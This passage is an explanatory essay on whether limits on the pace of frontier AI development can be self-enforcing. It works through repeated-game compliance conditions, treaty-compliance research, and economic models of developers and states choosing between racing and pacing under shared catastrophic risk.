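# Self-enforcing rules for frontier AI under rapid technological change

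## What makes a rule self-enforcing

A rule is self-enforcing if each party, given what it expects the others to do, prefers to keep it even without an outside authority to compel compliance. Economists have used the idea to work out when rival sellers will stick to a common price and how reputation could keep merchants honest. Political scientists have debated how far it explains why governments keep treaties. In artificial intelligence (AI), the idea bears on whether the companies that build the most capable systems, and the governments that host them, would keep to a limit on the speed of development when each could gain by breaking it.

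The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead other American AI firms, soon voiced support. They also report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbent firms and their profits. Another obstacle is that a firm that slows down may only hand the lead to a rival that does not. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down anyway, without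 a government forcing them to.

The parties in such a bargain are governments and frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A government can act as the outside authority over a company on its own territory, using courts and fines, but in a bargain with another government it is a party that nobody can compel. Fudenberg and Koh model the players as firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

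The rules differ mainly in who makes them. A developer writes its own safety framework, which commits it to certain safeguards before its models pass some level of capability. Companies jointly make industry pledges, and governments make treaties. But a company can rewrite its framework, signatories can withdraw from a pledge, and no world government enforces treaties. Unless a legislature steps in, only the parties' own interest in continuing keeps these rules in place.

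### Rules on paper and rules in force

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the Chicago economist Lester Telser (1980) describes agreements in which each party decides for itself whether to continue. A party quits only when it would gain more by quitting now than it can expect to gain by continuing, with later gains discounted to their present value. No outsider enforces the agreement, determines whether a violation took place, assesses the damages or imposes a penalty. The parties must do these jobs themselves, which a court would do for an ordinary contract, or go without them.

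*A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 2009) opens a later chapter with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler ought not to keep faith when doing so would be against his interest and the reasons that made him bind himself no longer exist. This bleak premise is useful for designing rules because it implies that an agreement with such a ruler lasts exactly as long as keeping it serves his interest.

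A workable way to separate self-enforcing rules from law backed by courts is by whether a third party with no stake in the game enforces the behavior. Greif (2000), in *Historical (and Comparative) Institutional Analysis*, sets that special case aside and studies the general case, in which every motive has to come from the people involved. A speeding fine belongs to the special case, because drivers pay it when outside police and judges enforce it. The distinction is not absolute, since police and judges have motives of their own and nobody compels the officials at the top of a legal system. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, therefore insist that a full account of why anybody obeys a law must also explain why the enforcers do their jobs, which again depends on what each of them expects other people to do.

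Greif and Kingston contrast two views of institutions. The older view, which they trace to the economist Douglass North, is that institutions are "the rules of the game in a society" and that enforcing them is a separate matter that takes resources. The newer view is that an institution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that persists because each person does best by continuing to do their part, given what everyone else does. In their example, Americans drive on the right because they expect others to do the same and want to avoid a collision. If a legislature enacted a rule that women drive on the right and men on the left, it would never take hold, however clear the text, because nobody would have a reason to follow it.

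Many laws remain on the books without being enforced as written. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, mention a French law of 1799 against women wearing trousers, which was still formally in force in 2010 although no one had tried to enforce it for a long time. Their better example is the American speed limit, because everyone knows about it. Where the sign reads 65 miles per hour, many cars travel at up to 75. Hindriks and Guala suggest this can happen if the police fine everyone driving at 75 or more and no one below 70. Drivers then have a reason to stay under 75, the police have a reason to leave them alone, and the limit in force is about ten miles per hour above the posted one. In an AI safety framework, a looser threshold could similarly replace the written one in practice if staff, rivals and regulators all came to expect action only at the looser one.

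Greif writes that a rule people do not follow "remains a dead word with no influence on behavior." A voluntary pledge can be such a rule from the start. If five developers sign a promise to halt all training next month, but each expects the other four to carry on despite the signatures, none of them has a reason to halt.

Scholars disagree about whether "institution" should name the rule or the equilibrium. Hindriks and Guala include both, defining institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium", in which people use the rule to coordinate and the equilibrium explains why they keep using it. Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, replied that the equilibrium is the fundamental part. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objected that definitions serve to classify things and that behavioral outcomes such as equilibria are a poor basis for them. Hodgson's usage is more convenient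 for AI commitments because a safety framework remains a rule, with a text that anyone can read, even in a year when its author ignores it. "Self-enforcing" then describes a property that a rule can gain or lose over time.

### The dilemma in a single round

The relevant kind of equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two developers have agreed on a limit. Each can keep to it or race, which means developing capabilities at full speed. The table gives invented payoffs for one quarter, with the row developer's payoff first.

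| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival keeps the limit, a firm earns 5 by racing and 3 by keeping it too. If its rival races, the firm earns 1 by racing and nothing by keeping the limit. Racing is better either way, so both firms race and earn 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, so a limit that the firms adopt for a single quarter is a dead word in Greif's sense.

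Hindriks and Guala add that mutual defection in this game is an equilibrium but hardly an institution, because the players can reach it without coordinating. A firm can race without considering what its rival will do, but keeping a limit is worthwhile only if others keep it too.

The ranking of the payoffs is a debatable assumption about AI. A firm that fears its own racing could cause a disaster may value racing alone at less than 5, perhaps less than 3, which would weaken or remove the dilemma. The numbers above describe the harder case, in which a firm gains in the short run by cheating.

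### Deriving the compliance condition

Repetition changes the sums. Let the two firms face the same choice every quarter with no known final quarter, and let three letters stand for what a firm can earn in one of them:

- C is the payoff when both keep the limit (3 in the example).
- T, the temptation payoff, is what a firm earns while it breaks the limit and the other still keeps it (5).
- P is the payoff when both race (1).

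The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a firm puts on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. With d = 0.95, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.95 if it comes next quarter and about 0.81 if it comes in a year. The detection lag k is the number of quarters between a breach and its discovery, during which the breaching firm collects T.

Suppose both firms follow a grim trigger strategy, in which each keeps the limit until it discovers a breach and then races forever. Would either firm want to break the limit first?

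A firm that keeps the limit forever earns C now, dC next quarter, d²C the quarter after that, and so on. The series adds up to

C / (1 − d).

A firm that breaks the limit earns T for k quarters and P in every quarter afterwards. It has no reason to breach once and then behave, since the first breach is enough to bring on the punishment and T beats C in the meantime. Its total is

T(1 − dᵏ) / (1 − d) + dᵏP / (1 − d).

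Keeping the limit is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives C ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP, which is the same as C ≥ T − dᵏ(T − P). Moving the terms around leaves the compliance condition:

**dᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P).**

The left side is the weight a firm puts today on the moment when the punishment begins, which shrinks as the lag grows. On the right, the numerator is the extra profit per quarter from cheating, and the denominator is the drop in the cheat's income once the other side responds. If cheating is unprofitable today, it will also be unprofitable at later dates, because the future looks the same from every quarter in which nobody has cheated.

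With C = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d = 0.95 per quarter, keeping the limit forever is worth 3/0.05 = 60, and the next table compares that with the value of a breach for several lags.

| Detection lag (quarters) | dᵏ | Value of breaking the limit | Is 60 at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 24.0 | yes |
| 4 | 0.815 | 34.8 | yes |
| 8 | 0.663 | 46.9 | yes |
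| 13 | 0.513 | 58.9 | yes |
| 14 | 0.488 | 61.0 | no |

A breach could therefore stay hidden for 13 quarters, more than three years, and still be unprofitable. The lag can be this long mostly because of the example's assumptions. The firms are fairly patient, the punishment never ends, and the payoffs never change, which is a very strong assumption about frontier AI. The example also assumes that a cheat loses its advantage on the day of discovery, when its income drops to P, the payoff in an even race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability accumulates, and a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A firm that has pulled ahead in secret is still ahead when its rival starts to respond. That head start raises what the cheat earns after discovery, so the limit holds only if breaches are discovered sooner.

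The lack of a known end date also matters. If both firms knew which quarter would be the last, neither would have anything to lose by racing in it. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the quarter before, so both would race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. Uncertainty about when the end will come is enough to prevent this.

The threat behind a self-enforcing rule must also be credible. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose a government vows to close its entire AI industry for good if a rival government breaks a treaty. If the rival believes the vow, it complies, the government never has to act on its vow, and neither side can gain by changing course alone. Yet after a real breach, the government would much rather keep its industry. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring subgame perfection,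 which means the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those nobody expects. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) applied this standard to employment, modeling the unwritten understandings between a firm and its worker as perfect equilibria of a repeated game. They built on Robert Aumann's 1974 insight that the equilibrium points of a game can be viewed as self-enforcing agreements.

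Grim trigger passes the test when firms detect a breach immediately. After a breach, each firm expects the other to race, and racing is the best response to racing, so carrying out the threat leaves a firm no worse off than the other's racing already has. Whether real companies would keep racing forever when both could do better by cooperating again is a separate question for the study of penalties.

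### What the folk theorem proves

The general result behind the example is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it does the best it can for itself. In the example the floor is 1, since a firm can always race and the worst its rival can do in return is race too. If the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives every player more than its floor on average can be an equilibrium, subject to some technical conditions when there are more than two players.

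The theorem is encouraging for anyone hoping that AI companies will restrain themselves, because it shows that restraint need not fail in a prisoner's dilemma. But it also allows lopsided pacts. Suppose both firms keep the limit in odd quarters, while in even quarters firm A races and firm B holds back. A averages about 4 a quarter and B about 1.5. If each firm discovers a breach within the quarter and d is 0.95, B still does better by complying. In the quarters when B must hold back, its future under the pact is worth about 29, against 20 if it races and brings on permanent racing. In odd quarters, the figures are about 31 and 24. The pact is therefore self-enforcing, though few people would call it fair and in half the quarters it restrains only B.

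Permanent racing is also an equilibrium, and it doesn't require firms to be patient. If each firm expects the other to race forever, its best reply is to race forever, whether d is 0.99 or 0.1. Rasmusen (1992) summarizes the theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. The theorem doesn't give the probability that firms will pace rather than race, or explain how companies that now race would come to expect restraint from one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, racing and pacing are likewise both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, so how the firms settle on one of them is a separate problem.

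The theorem also requires companies to be "patient". It guarantees that some discount factor below 1 is high enough, but companies' actual discount factors may be lower. In the example with a lag of one quarter, the requirement is d ≥ 0.5, which almost any company that expects to stay in business would meet, but with a lag of 13 quarters it rises to about 0.948.

Early versions of the theorem assume that players see one another's moves, but AI developers see only product launches, published test results, hiring and rumor. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the result to players who see only public outcomes that depend partly on chance. Its central condition is that there are ways of playing in which any deviation by one player affects the probabilities of public outcomes differently from any deviation by another. If a sudden jump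 in what AI products can do looked the same whichever of two developers had broken the limit, developers could tell that somebody had cheated but not who, so they could not direct their response at the cheat alone. Like the earlier versions, the theorem requires players to discount the future very little.

### When good compliance means a shallow rule

Parties may have a perfect compliance record because they promised only what they intended to do anyway, so the record does not show that a rule can constrain anyone. Such a rule is trivially self-enforcing because breaking it gains nothing (T = C). The right side of the compliance condition is then zero, so the condition holds at any lag for any party that cares about the future at all.

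In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) criticise the treaty research of what they call the managerial school, which includes Abram and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had found that states generally comply with their agreements and that enforcement plays little part in this. They attributed lapses to ambiguous texts, states' limited capacity, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency, and thought punishment mostly too costly and too political to be useful. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is good, but not that enforcement is therefore unimportant.

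They argue that the treaties that exist tend to be easy to keep, because governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to see broken. Their analogy is a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not cut them. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals do nothing for the music. She doesn't consider that orchestras which rarely rehearse choose easier pieces, such as Haydn rather than Mahler.

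The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states with a discount factor of 0.95 would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no agreement. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than 37.19 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty as the cuts deepen. Similarly, the right side of the compliance condition, (T − C) / [(T − C) + (C − P)], rises toward 1 when the temptation to cheat, T − C, grows faster than the benefit of cooperation, C − P.

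Their historical cases mostly fit this argument. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and Downs and colleagues quote James Murdoch and Todd Sandler's conclusion that the protocol codified reductions that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they rank as the most ambitious arms agreement ever drafted, had the most breaches. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced.

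The deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are the awkward cases for this argument. The strategic arms reduction agreements cut warheads by 40 percent with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that those cuts may be shallower than they look, since the fall of the Soviet system had changed what the two sides would have done anyway. That may well be right, but it also shows how heavily their argument depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty. They also concede that showing that compliance figures can mislead does not show that enforcement matters, and that if true prisoner's dilemmas are rare among the problems treaties deal with, the argument "fizzles".

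The objection applies strongly to AI. A developer that promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities, and would have done so anyway for commercial reasons, will have a perfect record, but that record is no evidence of whether it would hold back a profitable model. Judging a rule's depth requires an estimate of what the developer would have done without it. Downs and colleagues offer two crude baselines, the state of affairs at signing or the trend in the years before. Fast progress makes both less reliable. A ceiling set well above today's models does not constrain a developer on the day of signing, but the same ceiling may constrain it severely a year later.

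The condition can also test the managerialists' case for transparency, which is that a high chance of discovery deters violations by itself because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. Suppose that a developer caught cheating simply returns to the limit and the others carry on as before, so that it earns C after discovery instead of P. The right side then becomes (T − C)/(T − C), which is 1, and for any d below 1 no lag of a quarter or more satisfies dᵏ ≥ 1. Quick discovery makes cheating less profitable, but if cheating is profitable at all, only some loss after discovery can make it unprofitable.

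### The quantities behind the condition

The condition depends on five quantities: the payoff from mutual compliance C, the temptation payoff T, the payoff from mutual racing P, the discount factor d and the detection lag k. Doubling all three payoffs, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the threshold, because it depends only on the ratio between the gain from cheating (T − C) and the benefit of cooperation (C − P). In the base example both are 2, so the threshold is 0.5. If C rises from 3 to 4 and T and P stay the same, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the tolerable lag rises from 13 quarters to 27.

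The discount factor reflects both impatience and the risk that the arrangement will end. If a firm sees a 5 percent chance each quarter that it will end for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct, the firm should multiply its discount factor of 0.95 by another 0.95. This lowers the factor to about 0.90 and the tolerable lag from 13 quarters to 6. According to Greif and Kingston, Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared fisheries, forests and pastures found that successful rules were more likely in groups with few decision makers, long time horizons and similar interests. There are few frontier developers, which helps, but long horizons are harder to count on in an industry whose members expect it to look different in two years.

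The lag depends on how well the parties can observe one another, so formal bodies can help even when they have no power to punish. Milgrom, North and Weingast asked why merchants would need formal institutions if reputation can secure good behavior. One answer suggested by the condition is that an inspector or a shared register reduces k by bringing a breach to light sooner, and the parties can then punish it themselves. Greif and Kingston give a modern parallel in the online marketplace eBay, where trust rested at first on user ratings, but the company had to add formal rules against cheating as the number of traders grew.

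Each party has its own estimates of the five numbers, and a limit holds only if the condition is met for every party whose breach would wreck it. Suppose the leading developer has the payoffs of the base example, while a challenger thinks a secret sprint would be worth 9 a quarter to it instead of 5. The challenger's threshold is 6/8, or 0.75, and it would comply only if breaches were detected within five quarters. An inspection regime that takes two years to find a breach would deter the leader but not the challenger. If the leader can work out that the challenger would cheat, it has no reason to keep to the limit until the breach is proven.

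## When shared danger makes restraint worthwhile

The payoffs so far leave out the danger that makes people want a limit on frontier AI. In the compliance condition, only the rival's response deters a firm from cheating. If racing could also cause a disaster that ends both firms' business, a firm that cheats risks losing its own future profits in that disaster as well.

In the earlier example, a small risk of disaster is enough to make a firm keep the limit, even if nobody would ever notice a breach. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the limit forever is worth 60 to the firm, and 57 of that comes after the current quarter. Racing for one quarter and then going back to the limit gains it 2. If that quarter of racing carries a chance h of a disaster that ends all profits for good, the expected loss is 57h, which is more than 2 once h exceeds about 3.5 percent.

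Shared danger makes restraint worthwhile only while the rival keeps the limit too. If the danger comes from whichever system is most advanced, a firm whose rival is racing faces the same chance of disaster whether or not it races, so it does better to race and earn 1 a quarter than to hold back and earn 0. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem, in which each firm does best by matching its rival's choice.

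At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when somebody asked if he would call for a pause that all his rivals were certain to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

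In the later model, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A larger gap above the threshold never lowers the hazard, and the hazard continues during a pause because existing systems are still ahead of safety. Firms that are level with the threshold can avoid the hazard by pacing, which means developing at exactly speed g.

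Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits at rate α − β. Firms discount future profits at rate r, so a low r corresponds to a discount factor close to 1. A disaster costs a firm only its remaining profits. The firm does not count lives lost outside it, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if it did.

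The hazard climbs as a race goes on, which makes it awkward to compare with anything. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define an *effective hazard*, written λ below. It is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the true, climbing hazard. Profit that grows at a steady rate x is worth 1/(r − x) per unit of current profit, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. So if both firms start level with each other and with the threshold, the two futures are worth

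- pacing forever: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]
- racing forever: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when **λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**. The right side is the net growth a firm gives up when both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g. The firm loses (1 − g)α because its own product improves more slowly, but regains (1 − g)β because its rival's product also improves more slowly.

A firm that slows alone gets nothing back, so it loses the full (1 − g)α, which is the second cutoff. If the effective hazard exceeds this cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that will never slow. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities as follows.

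| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing. Firms on the threshold cannot pace forever. |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing. Racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. |

These results concern strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Threats based on past conduct can't sustain permanent pacing at low hazards either, because a firm on the threshold can get the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger supports permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as mutual racing.

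In this model, if the firms start on the threshold and see each other's capabilities immediately, they can sustain restraint unless both would rather race. The familiar dilemma returns when a firm can hide its progress before deployment. In the low-hazard region, where both firms prefer to race, everyone else is still in danger because a race that stays above the threshold forever eventually ends in disaster. The firms accept this because they value the profits they earn before the disaster more than those they would lose to it.

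### A worked case with two outcomes

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Their hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a slope that makes the effective hazard 0.9. If both firms slow down, each gives up 0.5 in growth to escape that hazard, which is worthwhile. A firm that slows alone gives up 1, which is more than the hazard justifies. Both racing and pacing are therefore equilibria. When the firms are tied at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and racing is worth 0.3448.

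Now suppose one firm has a small lead, with capability 0.20, right at the threshold, against its rival's 0.10. The rival always races. If the leader paces, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat during that time because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away, and the interval is worth about 0.150. The leader then resumes racing from a tie, which is worth 0.3448 at that point, or 0.189 after discounting. Pacing is therefore worth 0.3396 in total, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start, so the leader rejects it.

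If the rival instead began to pace once it had caught up, the second part would be worth 0.4 before discounting and the total would be about 0.370, which is 7 percent better than racing. The slowdown is the same in both cases, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the leader expects the rival to do after catching up.

In the strategy that supports pacing, the leader holds back while the firm behind runs at full speed until it draws level. The leader therefore has to be willing to give up its lead, and it has to start in time. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader would have to forgo growth for a long time, under a high hazard, while safety catches up, so it prefers to keep racing. Two firms that could have kept a limit early may therefore be unable to agree on one later, even though only the distance to safety has changed.

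Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In the model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system turns out to be misaligned, both suffer a loss D. When a state compares being first with being second, the expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so the decision to deploy doesn't depend on D. States therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a larger D only widens the range of conditions in which this happens. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack survives, so a bigger potential disaster deters attack.

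The algebra is right, but the loss cancels only because somebody deploys in both of the cases that a state compares. The comparison excludes a future in which neither deploys. Tan defends this by arguing that the race is already under way and that the opponent will accelerate by default. If the opponent does accelerate, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also race at any effective hazard up to the upper cutoff. The disagreement is about whether the default can change, and Tan's model can't test this because it treats the default as fixed.

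### Why faster safety progress and patience help

Faster safety research encourages racing by making a race less dangerous. But it also narrows the gap between full speed and the safe speed, so pacing sacrifices less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first when the hazard rises with distance at a steady or diminishing rate.

In the worked case, if g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the slope of the hazard stays the same, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.26. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, falls further, from 1 to 0.2. Racing is no longer an equilibrium because the hazard now exceeds the cutoff.

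Racing stops being an equilibrium only if the hazard rises steeply enough. The required slope falls as g approaches full speed, but not to zero. In the worked case, it stays above about 4. If the hazard rises more gently than that, two firms that each expect the other to race will keep racing however fast safety research moves.

Patience matters only through the effective hazard, because the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate r. A race becomes more dangerous as it continues, and a patient firm gives more weight to the later stages, so they deter it in addition to its rival's retaliation. If r falls from 3 to 2 in the worked case, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, and racing again ceases to be an equilibrium. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would make no difference.

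The safety speed g is fixed from outside, so these results say nothing about whether firms would pay for the research that raises it.

### How much speed comes from the prize

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint can hold, but their numbers are not meant to describe the actual industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar problem in months and probabilities. It models a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research. A disaster at any one of them wipes out what all three have at stake. If there is no disaster, each keeps its ordinary business and one wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival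 by 2.5.

Gan asks how large a cut in danger would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. For the three developers acting together, the cut in cumulative hazard has to match the cost of waiting, 0.25 percent a month. For one of them acting alone it is 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. The difference has two causes:

- Each developer bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, yet keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. This raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75 percent.
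- A head start takes winning chances from the other two. This adds about 7.5 percentage points. It is worth nothing to the group, because somebody wins the prize at any speed.

The table shows the results if a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of causing disaster. Gan takes this figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
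|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

The race is riskier than the common rule because developers compete for a prize for speed and because each ignores some of the hazard it adds. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk. If each developer first has to count all the hazard it adds, research falls to 3.1 percent and risk to 33 percent, which leaves the prize responsible for only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share. Gan reports the average of the two figures, 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent when the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent.

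The contest's large role also follows partly from how the model is set up. Gan assumes that developers put half their computing power into capability research, then fits the strength of the contest to produce that share. The exercise shows that if developers face a 75 percent risk and still race that fast, impatience and the neglect of other developers' losses can't explain their speed. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, those two factors can explain it without any contest. Fast development might therefore mean that the prize is very attractive or that the people in charge think the danger is small, and an observer can't tell which from the speed alone.

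More developers make the problem worse in two models with different assumptions. In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a newcomer adds resources as well as competition. If every newcomer also adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as the industry grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan computes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each.

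Open publication has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each would also be advancing a shared frontier and would take the full hazard into account. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anybody imposing it. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, developers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is released. The last is a serious gap, since the model covers only a domestic industry.

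A developer that slows alone reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. When one of the three developers cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Rivals respond to a small cut by slowing if the prize is large compared with their ordinary business, and by speeding up if it is small. Faster racing also offsets part of the benefit of extra safety work. If all three raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, they race faster and the risk is still 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety work under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the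 race because it doesn't limit how fast each company goes.

Gan also argues that a joint pledge on speed would collapse, since each signatory would gain by speeding up again. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because their firms can respond to rivals at any time, while Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff and cannot respond if a rival breaks its word. A pledge among Gan's developers is therefore like the one-quarter limit in the first example. Gan's 8.3 percent is best read as a measure of the temptation to speed up, which a response would have to outweigh. Gan treats agreements with detection and response in a separate study.

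### A frontrunner and a laggard

Most formal work on this subject goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which models teams that each decide once how much safety to give up for speed. The teams do not watch their rivals and react. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single decision but drops the earlier model's restriction that the harm from losing control cannot exceed the value of winning.

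The model concerns a moratorium on artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. Without a disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner takes. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by C. Racing against a state that pauses improves the chance of winning, especially when the outcome depends more sharply on who is ahead.

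The appendix gives formulas for how bad the disaster must be before each state prefers to pause. The next table applies them to the case where the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and the outcome depends sharply on the lead. In the second column, the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Smallest C at which the state pauses | States level | One state well ahead |
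|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any |
| Frontrunner, even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

When the states are level and C lies between 1.6 and 8.9, both a joint pause and a joint race are stable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. Below 1.6 they race. When one state has a clear lead and C = 3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard overtakes it, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". From 3.6 upward, a joint pause is the only stable outcome, because the frontrunner's pause no longer depends on trust. A moratorium therefore needs more fear but less trust when one state has a clear lead than when the states are level.

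How much a state would lose by being defeated also matters. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the first threshold for level states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubt about who would win a race also lowers this threshold.

In the model, a country that pauses alone when C is moderate gives its rival an enormous advantage, but a joint pause does not. This result addresses a common objection to a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued that an American moratorium would hand China such an advantage. The commentator pointed to a plan by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, to invest over 53 billion dollars on the way to superintelligence.

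Roussel and colleagues also claim that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence, which is weaker than their algebra, consists of open letters, opinion polls, summit declarations and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. It shows that many people worry but not what a government would give up, and governments can sign a declaration of concern while giving up almost nothing.

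### Parties that reject the premises

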